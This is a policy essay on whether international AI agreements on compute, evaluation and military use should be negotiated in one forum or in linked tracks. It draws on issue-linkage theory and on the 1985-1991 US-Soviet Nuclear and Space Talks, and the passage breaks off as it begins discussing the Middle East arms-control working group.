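# International AI agreements: one overarching forum or linked negotiating tracks

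## How international talks can be divided and linked

International AI agreements are commitments between states about how they build, test or use artificial intelligence. Binding ones are rare. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy as the first legally binding treaty on the subject. More demanding ideas, such as an international limit on the size of training runs, remain proposals. Before states can bargain over any of them, they have to decide which subjects belong in the same negotiation, a question familiar to arms-control and trade negotiators.

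Three subjects that an AI agreement might cover involve different officials and different secrets, which raises the question of whether one negotiation should handle them all. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is a matter for trade and export-control officials, and much of the sensitive information belongs to chip makers and data-centre operators. Evaluation, the testing of models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, needs AI researchers and government testing bodies. Test results can be secret too, since they may show how to misuse a model. Military use, from weapons to nuclear command, is the responsibility of defence ministries, which guard their plans from civilian colleagues as well as from rivals.

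An agreement on compute could be strict or modest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a strict one, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Authorities would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, outside monitored facilities. A much lighter agreement might only require owners to register their chips, one of the measures described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). An evaluation agreement might set common tests, require states to share the results and specify what happens when a model fails. A military agreement could keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions, restrict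 some autonomous weapons, or only require states to notify each other of incidents.

### Four structures

One option is a single forum where each state sends one delegation and all subjects share one agenda and one text. States can easily trade concessions across subjects because the same people negotiate everything. But a specialist in chip supply chains has to sit through talks on nuclear command, and information needed for one subject may reach people who do not need it.

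An umbrella forum keeps a common mandate and leadership but splits the work into tracks, each a set of talks with its own agenda, negotiators and possibly its own agreement. A well-known example is the US-Soviet arms talks that opened in Geneva in 1985. A much larger one is the Doha Round, the trade negotiation that World Trade Organization (WTO) members launched in 2001. Wolfe (2008), in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, counts four major negotiating groups and three less central ones under a Trade Negotiations Committee.

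A framework convention is a treaty with general duties and procedures, to which states add protocols with specific rules. Matz-Lück's *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* (2009) explains that the parent treaty sets the objectives, broad commitments and system of governance, and leaves specific targets to parallel or later agreements. The UN's climate convention works this way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* summarises advice from Maas and Villalobos, who prefer this form for AI because a string of separate treaties could fragment the law. Because the framework could be too broad, they also want the parties to list likely protocols at the outset, with timelines for negotiating them. Matz-Lück is less enthusiastic about the form, since protocols are still subject to the law of treaties and a parent convention does not in itself make them easier to negotiate.

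States can also hold entirely separate talks, each with its own members, mandate and end date. This often produces a regime complex, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) defines as an array of partly overlapping institutions without a hierarchy. Some research on centralising AI governance expects one to form for AI. If one set of talks breaks down, the others can continue. The drawbacks are gaps, duplication and forum shopping, where a state takes an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give it the result it wants.

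AI issues do not divide cleanly into separate negotiating tracks. A model that can plan cyberattacks, for example, is relevant to talks on both evaluation and military use. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), which considers a core track for the safety of advanced AI, concedes that focusing on advanced AI alone may create artificial divisions in the field.

### Four kinds of link

The choice of structure does not determine how much one track can delay another. Tracks within an umbrella forum can each conclude independently, and governments can make formally separate talks fully dependent on each other.

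The loosest way to link negotiating tracks is to give them a shared leader or timetable. Someone can then follow all the tracks, time an offer in one to help another, and report on the whole to a head of government, but any track may still conclude by itself. A conditional conclusion is a stronger link, because no text is final until the others are. Conditional entry into force lets negotiators finish their texts at different times, but none takes legal effect until every part is ready.

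WTO ministers combined several of these ties when they launched the Doha Round in 2001. Their declaration made the "conduct, conclusion and entry into force" of the results parts of a single undertaking, the trade term for a package deal that members accept or reject as a whole. Wolfe reads "conduct" to mean that all the negotiating groups would work at the same time, "conclusion" to mean that nothing was final until every member had agreed on every subject, and "entry into force" to mean that no member would be bound by the new provisions until all were. The last condition protects a state from being bound by its concessions if a key partner fails to ratify. The declaration made an exception for early agreements, which members could put into effect provisionally or for good and would count when judging the overall balance at the end.

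The remaining link is technical dependence, which means that one rule cannot work without another. It exists whether or not negotiators want it. For example, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that to enforce a compute threshold for large training runs, the parties must also specify which types of chip to track. Two delegations could write the threshold and the chip list separately, but the threshold would be of little use until the list existed.

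The link between compute and evaluation is looser. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when states should relax a cap on training compute. He considers having a council of experts judge whether the risks had fallen far enough, but finds it difficult to decide exactly what to ask the council. If asked to forecast catastrophe, it might overrule governments' own view of the risk, while narrower technical questions would be easier to settle but might miss part of the danger. He recommends a fixed period instead, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. Under either approach, those negotiating the cap need to know what kind of evidence about AI safety will count. They therefore need to talk to the negotiators working on evaluation, but the two subjects need not share a forum.

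The distinction matters when talks stall, because states can drop a political condition that ties one track to another (called delinking) but cannot separate a threshold from the means of checking it.

### Why linking issues can create a deal

Linkage, in the political sense, means making progress or agreement in one track depend on another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, distinguish two reasons for it. They write that most of the prominent cases of their time looked like attempts by countries with strong bargaining or veto power in one area to extend that power to others. Drawing on the economic theory of exchange, they add that linkage can also benefit everyone, because countries that value issues differently can trade concessions across them, much as two people can swap goods that each values less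 than the other does.

A small example with invented payoffs shows how. Suppose state X wants relief from chip export controls (issue 1), and state Y wants inspections of data centres (issue 2). Each number is a state's gain or loss compared with no agreement.

| | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | +5 | −3 |
| Issue 2 | −3 | +5 |
| Issues 1 and 2 together | +2 | +2 |
| Issue 3 | −4 | +1 |
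| All three together | −2 | +3 |

State Y refuses a deal on issue 1 alone, and state X refuses one on issue 2 alone. If they negotiate the two issues together, each state has a net gain of 2, so they can reach a deal that neither separate negotiation could have produced.

If the states add issue 3, say a limit on a weapon in which X leads, X falls to −2 and walks away. The package still has a combined value of +1, so Y could in principle get X to sign by compensating it with something worth more than 2 and less than 3. But the two states would do better to drop issue 3, since the smaller package has a combined value of 4. If X lost only 1.5 on issue 3, it would end at +0.5 and might sign, while Y would get 3. That outcome is closer to the use of bargaining power that Tollison and Willett saw in the prominent cases, and from outside it can look just like a mutual trade.

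Sebenius (1983) makes the general form of this argument in *Negotiation arithmetic*, which treats the issues and parties in a negotiation as things negotiators choose. Adding or subtracting an issue can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that all sides prefer to none. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let one side gain by using power. Sebenius warns that complexity, transaction costs and the need for information may upset the calculation. The payoffs in the table are known and fixed, but real delegations have to guess at the other side's. Wolfe found that even the largest and most sophisticated developing-country delegations at the WTO admitted they did not really know their own alternatives to a deal.

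The Uruguay Round, the trade talks held from 1986 to 1993 before Doha, showed both the benefits and the drawbacks of linking issues. Wolfe writes that developing countries may not have wanted rules on investment and intellectual property, but had to accept some in return for new rules binding rich countries in areas such as textiles and tropical products. Many later thought the bargain was lopsided, and their complaints slowed efforts to start another round.

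*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) provided the first systematic evidence on whether linkage raises the odds of agreement, combining records of failed European alliance negotiations with a database of signed alliances. Between 1860 and 1945, an offer of trade cooperation raised the probability of an alliance agreement by 36 percentage points, or by at most 23 after allowing for offers that the historical record may have missed. For 1815 to 1859, when trade deals were a less accepted tool of European diplomacy, the effect was negative, though the sample was very small. Linkage offers were rare, with about 20 in some 300 negotiations between 1815 and 1945. The results support the idea that adding something the other side values can close a deal, but they provide much less evidence about a rule that binds several difficult security tracks together, since trade was offered to make the alliance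 more attractive and was seldom an equally hard problem.

Linking issues can also help keep states in an agreement. If some states limit dangerous AI training, states outside the agreement enjoy part of the added safety without accepting the limits. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, study the equivalent problem in environmental agreements. In their model, an agreement is stable only if no member would gain by leaving. One remedy is to link the public benefit, which outsiders share, to a club benefit, which only members receive. For example, suppose a state gets a benefit of 4 from staying in a safety agreement and 6 from free-riding on it, while a technology-sharing club gives it 5 as a member and nothing as an outsider. If the two are separate, the state joins the club and skips the safety agreement. If they are linked, staying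 in both is worth 9 and leaving both is worth 6, so the state stays. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining.

The club may lose members, however, because states willing to share technology might refuse once it comes with safety limits. Carraro and Marchiori therefore ask whether governments would choose linkage when nobody can impose it on them. They also report from earlier work that a coalition covering many issues may attract fewer countries than a narrow one.

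### What strict linkage costs

Under strict linkage, no track may conclude until all do. Under loose linkage, the tracks may share a mandate, leaders or a timetable, but each may conclude alone. Suppose compute, evaluation and military use each have a 60% chance of agreement, and success in one does not affect the others. Strict linkage would then give about a 22% chance of concluding all three and otherwise produce no agreement, while loose linkage would give about a 94% chance of concluding at least one.

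If three tracks each have an independent 60% chance of success, all three succeed 21.6% of the time, at least one succeeds 93.6% of the time, and the expected number of agreements is 1.8. Under strict linkage, a failure in any track blocks agreements reached in the others. This would happen in 72% of cases, when one or two tracks succeed and the rest fail.

Strict linkage may improve the odds by allowing trades like those in the table. To match the expected 1.8 agreements, it would have to raise the chance of the full package from 21.6% to 60%, since a 60% chance of three agreements also averages 1.8. That is a large increase to expect from a negotiating rule, and larger than the effect Poast found for trade offers. If the tracks remained independent, each would need about an 84% chance of success for the package to reach 60%.

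Much depends on the assumption that the tracks are independent. If all three depend on the general relationship between two governments, they will tend to succeed or fail together. At the extreme, where they always do, the full package has a 60% chance and strict linkage does not reduce the chance of agreement. Technical dependence also reduces the harm from linkage, since nothing is lost by holding back an agreement that cannot work without another.

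The calculation also gives every agreement the same value. Suppose instead that the military agreement is worth 8 and has a 30% chance of success, while the other two are worth 1 each and have a 75% chance each. The separate tracks then have an expected value of 3.9 out of 10, which strict linkage matches if the whole package has a 39% chance of success. A government that cares mainly about the hardest subject therefore has a reason to hold the easier agreements back, while one that wants any early reduction in risk has a reason to let them go ahead.

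Delegations also get more than one attempt at a deal, since they can come back with new offers and deadlines move. Ministers set a deadline of 1 January 2005 for the Doha round, but it was in its seventh year when Wolfe wrote in 2008. Delay could be a particular problem for AI. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with a given amount of compute to become more capable over time as algorithms and data improve. A finished compute limit that waited several years for a military agreement might therefore need renegotiating before it took effect.

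The best argument for a strict linkage rule is that a state that gets what it wants from an early deal has less reason to give ground later, though this loss of leverage is the hardest effect to quantify. In the 1990s governments concluded agreements on telecommunications, financial services and information technology outside any general trade round. Critics of the single undertaking cite these agreements as proof that separate deals work. Wolfe considers the examples misleading because the agreements were unfinished business from the Uruguay Round. He suggests that they may have hurt the Doha Round, because their supporters had what they wanted and no longer pressed for the rest. He adds that stand-alone talks on agriculture and services began in 2000 and "went nowhere". With so few cases, though, nobody can separate the effect of the linkage rule from the effects of a longer agenda and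 a WTO membership that had grown to 151.

Later events somewhat favour the critics. By the time WTO ministers met in Nairobi in 2015, members had reached an agreement on trade facilitation, one of the less central Doha subjects. It was the first multilateral agreement since the organisation's founding, but members still had not agreed on the full Doha package. The Congressional Research Service's *The WTO Nairobi Ministerial* records that the declaration left them divided over whether to reaffirm the Doha mandates.

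## The Nuclear and Space Talks, 1985 to 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva in March 1985. The talks show how linkage works when every subject is a hard security problem. Each side sent one delegation to negotiate on strategic weapons (the missiles and bombers that could reach the other's territory), intermediate-range missiles, and space weapons and missile defence. The Soviet Union wanted any cut in missiles to depend on new limits in space. By the end of 1991 the two governments had signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles and another on strategic weapons, but they had not signed one on space.

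### Why Moscow left the earlier talks and why it came back

Before 1985 the two governments held separate talks on strategic weapons (START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks) and intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). The INF talks covered the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit Western Europe, and the Pershing II and cruise missiles that NATO planned to deploy in response. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the NATO deployment if Moscow dismantled its own missiles. Moscow rejected the offer as one-sided (Hunt and Reynolds, *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*). When NATO began deploying its missiles in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks, and Moscow left the strategic talks the next month. It said it would not return until NATO removed the new missiles.

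By then Moscow also objected to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences, some of them based in space, against nuclear missiles, which Reagan had announced in March 1983. In January 1985 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told US Secretary of State George Shultz that a country with a working shield could launch a nuclear first strike with impunity, according to the American record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985). The problem gets worse as arsenals shrink. To take invented numbers, a shield that can stop 300 warheads makes little difference if the other side retaliates with 5,000, but it stops most of them if the other side has only 400. Shultz replied that Gromyko's argument became weaker as the number of offensive weapons fell, and that at zero it lost all force. He was right about zero, but Gromyko's worry applied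 to the years before it, when each side would still have enough missiles to attack but perhaps too few to be sure of retaliating.

The two governments had paired these subjects once before. SALT I, the first round of strategic arms talks, ended in 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an Interim Agreement that capped the number of offensive missile launchers. Cameron (2025) writes in *Negotiating Primacy* that Moscow had concluded by the early stages of those talks that large-scale missile defence was infeasible, and so preferred to limit it on both sides. But the Interim Agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

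American sceptics drew a different lesson from SALT I. *Protecting U.S. Interests at the Geneva Umbrella Talks* (1985), written by Manfred Hamm, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the Soviet build-up after 1972 had disproved the idea that giving up defences would secure restraint on missiles. Paul Nitze, who became Shultz's chief arms adviser, also thought SALT I had failed to stop the build-up. Moscow was asking for a bargain that many in Washington believed they had already tried.

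In June 1984 the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, proposed talks on space alone. The White House initially answered that talks on defensive weapons would also have to cover START and INF, and at the United Nations in September Reagan called for "umbrella talks". On 22 November the two governments announced that they would negotiate on "the whole range of questions concerning nuclear and outer space arms" (Reagan Library, 1984).

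This was an exchange across issues, but so far only of agenda items, and neither side had given up any weapons. Washington got its missile talks back while the NATO missiles stayed in Europe, and Moscow got space weapons on the agenda. The Los Angeles Times' *Full-Scale Arms Talks to Resume* observed that each side had in effect done something it had vowed never to do. A senior US official said the administration would talk about missile-defence research, but answered "No" when a reporter asked whether it would accept limits on that research.

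The umbrella format also let Moscow return to negotiations without admitting that it had backed down. Vladimir Lomeiko, the Soviet foreign ministry's spokesman, denied any reversal, saying these were completely new talks. American officials insisted that the mandate for the missile talks was exactly the same as before, but Shultz had already told Gromyko privately that he accepted the negotiations as new.

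### What the joint statement of January 1985 meant

Shultz and Gromyko met in Geneva on 7 and 8 January 1985 to settle what the talks would cover. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Shultz was under written instructions to keep START and INF issues separate in substance and, if possible, in procedure, to avoid a forum on space alone, and to protect SDI.

The joint statement defined the subject of the talks as "a complex of questions concerning space and nuclear arms", with all of them "considered and resolved in their interrelationship". Considering the questions together required little more than keeping them all in mind, but resolving them together could mean that none was settled until all of them were.

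The wording was mostly Soviet. The two sides' drafts are in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron March 1985 (2)*, a folder from the files of Jack Matlock, a White House adviser who attended the meetings. The first American draft announced "a new complex of negotiations" on interrelated questions. The Soviet draft referred to a complex of questions and contained the phrase about resolving them in their interrelationship. Gromyko told Shultz that the two ideas were not identical. Several negotiations can run side by side and end at different times, but questions that must be resolved together are much closer to a package.

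Gromyko also refused to let the statement call any of the weapons "defensive", because he regarded SDI as part of an offensive plan. In return for accepting his formula on interrelationship, the Americans got a final text that did not mention SDI. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US arms control agency, said the Soviets had pressed Washington until the last hours of the talks to abandon the programme, including research.

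In private, the two ministers were open about their different readings. Gromyko started from strict linkage across all three groups but allowed two exceptions. A group could settle an individual question early if it did not critically affect the others, though he expected few such questions. The two governments could also conclude agreements on wholly independent subjects, such as a ban on nuclear tests.

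Gromyko said that in practice, if one group had made progress after, say, ten meetings, the whole delegation would meet to see how the result fitted with the rest. Shultz asked whether the delegation would then judge if an agreement "could stand on its own or whether it should wait", and Gromyko confirmed that it would. This was more flexible than his opening rule, since he had accepted a procedure for deciding on exceptions and said he did not want to impose a law that every group must finish first.

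Shultz would not accept even the softer version as binding. He said the United States should not adopt a "self-denying ordinance" against agreements that served both sides, and suggested that a separate deal might fall under Gromyko's exceptions. This fits Hunt and Reynolds's account that he generally sought progress wherever he could and rejected the strict linkage that Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger had practised. At his press conference he said only that it would "have to be seen" whether one area could produce an agreement without the others.

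So both ministers issued the central phrase knowing that they disagreed about what it meant. If they had insisted on settling whether an INF treaty could stand alone, they might well have failed to agree on any talks. The ambiguity also helped later, because Moscow could release one subject from the package without asking Washington to amend anything.

### One delegation in three groups

On 26 January the two governments named their negotiators (Reagan Library, 1985). The head of each delegation also handled one of the three negotiating groups. Max Kampelman led the American delegation, and Senator John Tower and Maynard Glitman took the two groups he did not. Viktor Karpov led the Soviet delegation, with Yuli Kvitsinskiy and Alexei Obukhov in the other two groups.

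The full delegations first met on 12 March, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev succeeded Chernenko. In their fourth session they agreed to split into three groups, on strategic, intermediate-range and space weapons, which began work on 26 March, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Arms Negotiators Agree to Split Into 3 Working Groups*. Reagan and Shultz kept Nitze in Washington to connect the delegation with the top of the government.

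The opening rounds lasted until July and produced little. Edward Ifft, an experienced American negotiator, reported that the Soviets put "heavy stress" on banning space-strike arms and on linking such a ban with an INF solution and strategic cuts. His report appears in *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

The group on defence and space had the hardest job because the two sides could not agree on its subject. The Soviet Union wanted to ban weapons that could strike objects in space, or strike the Earth from space, while the United States wanted to discuss all missile defences, including the ground-based system the Soviets had already deployed. Shultz argued that nobody could verify a ban on research, partly because much of the relevant work, such as computing, had other purposes. Gromyko conceded that this was true "to a considerable degree",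 but wanted to stop the weapons at the later stages of development, testing and deployment. The two sides then spent years arguing over where research ended and testing began.

### How the link came apart

Moscow reduced its demands on space in steps. The table lists what Moscow asked for in return for agreements on missiles. Most of the entries come from the documents that Cameron cites.

| Date | Soviet condition on space or missile defence | Agreements it held up |
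|---|---|---|
| Spring 1985 | A ban on space weapons, covering SDI | Strategic and INF |
| November 1985 | No steps that would open an arms race in space | Strategic |
| May 1986 | Both sides stay in the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years, with clearer rules on research and testing | Strategic |
| October 1986 | Both stay in the treaty for 10 years and confine research on space-based parts to laboratories | Strategic and INF |
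| February 1987 | No condition on INF | Strategic |
| April 1987 | Both stay in the treaty and agree a list of devices not to put in space, or simply observe the treaty as ratified in 1972 | Strategic |
| September 1989 | No condition | None |

In September 1985, Moscow first loosened the link between offensive cuts and limits on defences by presenting a detailed proposal for offensive cuts without waiting for Washington to accept limits on defences in principle. This let the negotiators work on offensive cuts, but not yet finish an agreement. When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva that November, Gorbachev accepted the American goal of halving strategic arms. In their joint statement (Reagan Library, 1985), the two leaders said that "serious differences" remained on critical issues, and SDI was the main one.

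At the next summit, in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev linked all the issues again. A week earlier he had told his aides that halving strategic weapons was the priority and that they should not link it with space, according to notes used by Blanton and Savranskaya in *Reykjavik*. But in Iceland he offered large concessions, including cuts in the heavy missiles that Washington feared most, as part of a package with a ten-year commitment to the ABM Treaty.

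At the Reykjavik summit, officials meeting in working groups alongside the leaders made surprising progress. Sokov's *Reykjavik Summit* lists limits of 6,000 strategic warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles, a rule for counting bombers, and a cap of 100 intermediate-range missiles outside Europe. The leaders went much further, discussing the elimination of all nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on whether the United States could test parts of a missile defence in space. Reagan asked Gorbachev to allow it as a favour, Gorbachev replied that it was a matter of principle, and the summit ended with nothing signed.

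Linkage blocked some agreements at the summit more clearly than others. Blanton and Savranskaya think a deal to abolish nuclear weapons came very close and collapsed over SDI. Sokov doubts that such a deal would have survived even without the dispute over SDI. Washington's written proposal would have eliminated only ballistic missiles and left nuclear-armed aircraft, in which the United States had a large advantage, and the Soviet military found this completely unacceptable. He adds that the two sides later needed seven years to make cuts of less than half under START, so abolition within ten years was never realistic. This is a strong objection to the idea that SDI alone prevented abolition, but it does not apply to the INF agreement or the first round of strategic cuts, where the two sides had settled many of the main numbers and the condition on missile defence did stand in the way.

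Gorbachev left Reykjavik unwilling to "untie the package", even though a separate INF deal would have removed the Pershing missiles he had described as a gun to the Soviet temple. He soon softened his terms, telling the Politburo on 30 October that Moscow could now accept missile-defence tests in the air and on the ground, but not in space. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gromyko's successor, took this offer to Shultz in Vienna days later, but the Americans declined to discuss it. Sokov writes that the link "effectively locked" the negotiations for several months.

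In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles, though Sokov dates the change to the spring. Soviet scientists had been telling him that the Soviet Union could counter SDI far more cheaply than the Americans could build it. Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist just released from internal exile, made a similar case in a speech that month, calling SDI "a Maginot Line in space". In *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, von Hippel (2026) describes discussing the programme with Sakharov the night before the speech and later learning that the KGB had recorded and translated their conversation for Gorbachev. Gorbachev could therefore have read the argument, but this doesn't show that it changed his mind. He had already told the Politburo in March 1986 to stop being scared of SDI, and then made it the sticking point at Reykjavik.

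Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington in December 1987, about ten months after the delinking. The strategic treaty remained tied to space, which could prevent its conclusion, but negotiators still wrote most of it. The summit's joint statement (Reagan Library, 1987) recorded the limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery systems and added a limit of 1,540 warheads on 154 heavy missiles. The leaders hoped to sign the strategic treaty in the first half of 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*.

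The talks made very little progress on space itself. The United States answered the Soviet proposals of April 1987 by offering briefings, data exchanges, observation of certain tests and visits to defence installations. These were confidence-building measures that would not have prohibited anything.

In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to the new president, George H. W. Bush, suggesting that they "set aside, for the time being" their argument about weapons in space. Shevardnadze delivered the letter and said explicitly that Moscow would no longer make START depend on a space agreement. He proposed talks about which SDI activities the ABM Treaty permitted, but the Americans refused. At the same meeting he agreed to take sea-launched cruise missiles out of the START limits, another issue over which Gorbachev had threatened not to sign.

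The link between strategic arms and missile defense partly survived. When Bush and Gorbachev signed START in July 1991, the Soviet Union issued a unilateral statement that it might leave the treaty if the United States left the ABM Treaty. When the United States did so in 2002, Russia stayed in START but declared its successor, START II, which had never entered into force, null and void.

### What the three groups achieved

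The INF Treaty was the first US-Soviet agreement to eliminate a whole category of nuclear weapons. It covered land-based missiles worldwide, including shorter-range ones down to 500 kilometres, and von Hippel puts the number destroyed at about 2,700. At Reykjavik the two sides had discussed a cap of 100 missiles outside Europe, but the treaty allowed none. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over Russian testing of a cruise missile and Russia followed.

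START limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads, with no more than 4,900 of them on ballistic missiles. Von Hippel gives 1985 totals of about 12,000 for the United States and 10,000 for the Soviet Union. The treaty also halved the Soviet heavy missile force, from 308 to 154.

The real cuts were smaller than the headline figure because of how the treaty counted weapons on bombers. Each of up to 150 American bombers with cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, though a B-52 could carry 20. The United States could therefore deploy about 3,000 of these missiles while only 1,500 counted. Cameron cites an internal Soviet forecast that the two sides would end up with about 8,336 and 7,380 warheads. American officials thought the gap could be wider, at 9,500 to 7,000.

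The group on defence and space produced no agreement. SDI was in decline by 1991 anyway and ended with the Bush administration, although the United States returned to missile defence in a more modest form about a decade later. Jeremy Stone, an American arms-control advocate, had predicted at the 1987 meeting with Sakharov that the programme would collapse of its own weight. In hindsight, Moscow seems to have chosen poorly in holding up agreements on existing missiles to seek limits on a system that the United States never built, but neither side could know at the time what the research would produce. Shultz said that a successful research group could surprise everyone.

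### Which explanation fits best

The umbrella best explains why the talks resumed. Moscow had refused to return to the separate missile talks while NATO's missiles stayed in Europe, and it came back once space was on the agenda. *The Strategic Concept* puts more weight on Reagan's re-election in November 1984, which meant Moscow would have to deal with him for another four years. The election may well have affected the timing, but in June, when Chernenko could still hope for a different president, he had already asked for talks on space.

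The umbrella is a weaker explanation for the treaties. Its main attraction was the chance to trade limits on missile defence for deep cuts in missiles, but the two sides never made that trade. Once Gorbachev stopped making an INF agreement depend on the other talks, the INF negotiators could have reached much the same treaty in a separate forum. The umbrella did keep all three groups in session between crises, so negotiations were already under way when Moscow changed its policy.

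The dates support delinking more strongly. The INF talks were stuck after Reykjavik, and the two governments signed a treaty within a year of Moscow dropping the condition. The evidence for START is more mixed, since they needed another 22 months after Moscow delinked it in September 1989. They still disagreed about how to count cruise missiles on bombers and how to verify mobile missiles. Blanton and Savranskaya also blame American military objections to on-site inspection for years of delay. Delinking was necessary for START because Washington would not move on SDI, but it was not enough to produce a treaty.

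Hunt and Reynolds write that the early INF treaty also slowed progress on START by provoking a backlash among the military in both capitals. The resistance came from people who thought their governments had already given away too much, which is a different problem from the loss of leverage that worries defenders of package deals.

Gorbachev's change of policy is the most convincing explanation for the delinking. Hunt and Reynolds estimate that military spending took 20 to 30 per cent of Soviet economic output, and Gorbachev wanted to spend some of that on reform. He told aides before Reykjavik that the Soviet Union was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose another round of the arms race. He also thought that small advantages in the nuclear balance meant little when each side could destroy the other. By 1991 he was hoping for Western financial aid and hurried to settle the last START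 issues before a summit of rich countries in London. None of this explains the return to Geneva, because Gromyko had negotiated the umbrella before Gorbachev took power.

American bargaining strength is most visible in the treaties' terms. The INF Treaty was close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981. Cameron compares the two sides' opening positions on five START issues with the result and counts three American wins, one compromise that leaned towards Washington, and one Soviet win. The Soviets kept their mobile missiles, but with restrictions on where they could move. The Reagan administration had used linkage itself, withholding agreement to mobile missiles while it sought concessions elsewhere, including an end to Moscow's linkage of offensive and defensive talks.

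Cameron's scorecard may overstate how much Moscow lost. He reports that experts in the Soviet foreign ministry thought their country relied too heavily on large missiles in fixed silos, which an American first strike could destroy. They wanted a more balanced force anyway, so they could support some of the cuts Washington demanded. Von Hippel gives much of the credit to Gorbachev and to the protest movements in Europe and the United States, which pressed Reagan to negotiate seriously. Cameron thinks that pressure had faded by the second half of the decade and was never as strong as the pressure on Gorbachev.

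The evidence suggests that the umbrella restarted the talks, Gorbachev's priorities led him to remove the links, and American strength strongly influenced what the treaties contained. Because there was only one such negotiation, nobody can say how long Moscow would have stayed away if Washington had offered only separate missile talks.

### Did the umbrella give Moscow leverage?

The Heritage Foundation published Hamm's warning on 4 January 1985, three days before Shultz met Gromyko. Hamm argued that Washington had put SDI on the agenda by agreeing to umbrella talks, and that this gave Moscow considerable bargaining leverage. Moscow could offer a compromise on missiles to get SDI cancelled, and it could try to divide NATO by playing on West European unease about the programme. He also warned that explicit links between the subjects might stall the talks indefinitely. He wanted Washington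 to reject any format that could hold agreement on one set of issues "hostage to agreement on the others".

Hamm predicted the Soviet approach well. Gorbachev offered almost exactly this bargain at Reykjavik, and the talks did stall when he would not separate its parts. Hamm also thought Moscow might make concessions on INF because the umbrella had made it a secondary issue. Adelman noticed the same thing in Geneva that January, when the Soviets showed little interest in discussing intermediate-range missiles.

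He was wrong about who would gain. Moscow gave up the link in two stages without obtaining new limits on SDI or any other concession on missile defence. Linkage puts pressure on whichever side most wants the delayed agreements, and by 1987 that was Moscow. Gorbachev could block a missile treaty, but doing so also delayed the savings and calmer relations he wanted.

The outcome does not entirely refute the warning, because the administration followed much of Hamm's advice. Shultz refused to accept a binding link in January 1985, and Reagan refused to trade SDI away at Reykjavik. Other officials might have acted differently. Hamm reported that the State Department wanted to use SDI as a bargaining chip for cuts in heavy Soviet missiles, and Nitze was willing to limit parts of the programme for the right treaty. If they had prevailed, Moscow's leverage might have worked, but the result could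 also have been a deal that both sides preferred, with strategic cuts some years before 1991.

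## Regional talks with working groups: the Middle East and North Korea

Only two governments had to agree in Geneva. Two later umbrella forums had more parties, and in both, a dispute over nuclear weapons eventually stopped work on easier subjects. One was the Arms Control and Regional Security group (ACRS), where Israel and Arab states met between 1992 and 1995. The other was the Six-Party Talks on North Korea, which began in Beijing in 2003.

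### ACRS and the peace process around it

ACRS came out of the Madrid peace conference, which the United States and the Soviet Union convened in October 1991, after the Gulf War. The conference started bilateral talks between Israel and its neighbours on peace and territory. It also led to five multilateral groups, on water, refugees, the environment, economic development and arms control.

Notte and Kane (2022) interviewed 40 former delegates for *An Oral History of the Arms Control and Regional Security Working Group*. They report that Washington wanted the working groups to help the bilateral talks but progress slightly behind them. The Gulf states also put the bilateral talks first. Many Arab delegations feared that cooperating too quickly on regional issues would reward Israel with normal relations before it had made concessions to the Palestinians and Syria. Israel would have preferred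 to separate the two sets of talks.

A Steering Group was supposed to coordinate the five multilateral groups, but it mostly exchanged updates and set dates. One Egyptian delegate called its task impossible, since the economic group alone had 60 countries working on 10 to 15 sectors. Another pointed out that the bilateral negotiations were confidential, which made it hard for the multilateral groups to support them.

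Thirteen Arab states, Israel and a Palestinian delegation took part in ACRS. The organisers did not invite Iran, Iraq or Libya, and Syria and Lebanon refused to join until they had settled their own disputes with Israel. In *The Arms Control and Regional Security Working Group*, Jones (2011), who had handled Canada's part in the talks, finds it very difficult to imagine how the group could have agreed on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction without Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, because other governments suspected all four of working on such weapons. Most delegates in the oral history, however, thought limited membership was the only practical way to make progress at the time.

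The United States and Russia chaired the group. It began with seminars on American, Soviet and European experience of arms control, partly because some Arab delegations were not yet willing to negotiate directly with Israel. The group made decisions by consensus. Israel insisted on this rule because it feared that the Arab majority would outvote it, but the rule later allowed Egypt to block measures that Israel wanted.

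### Two baskets

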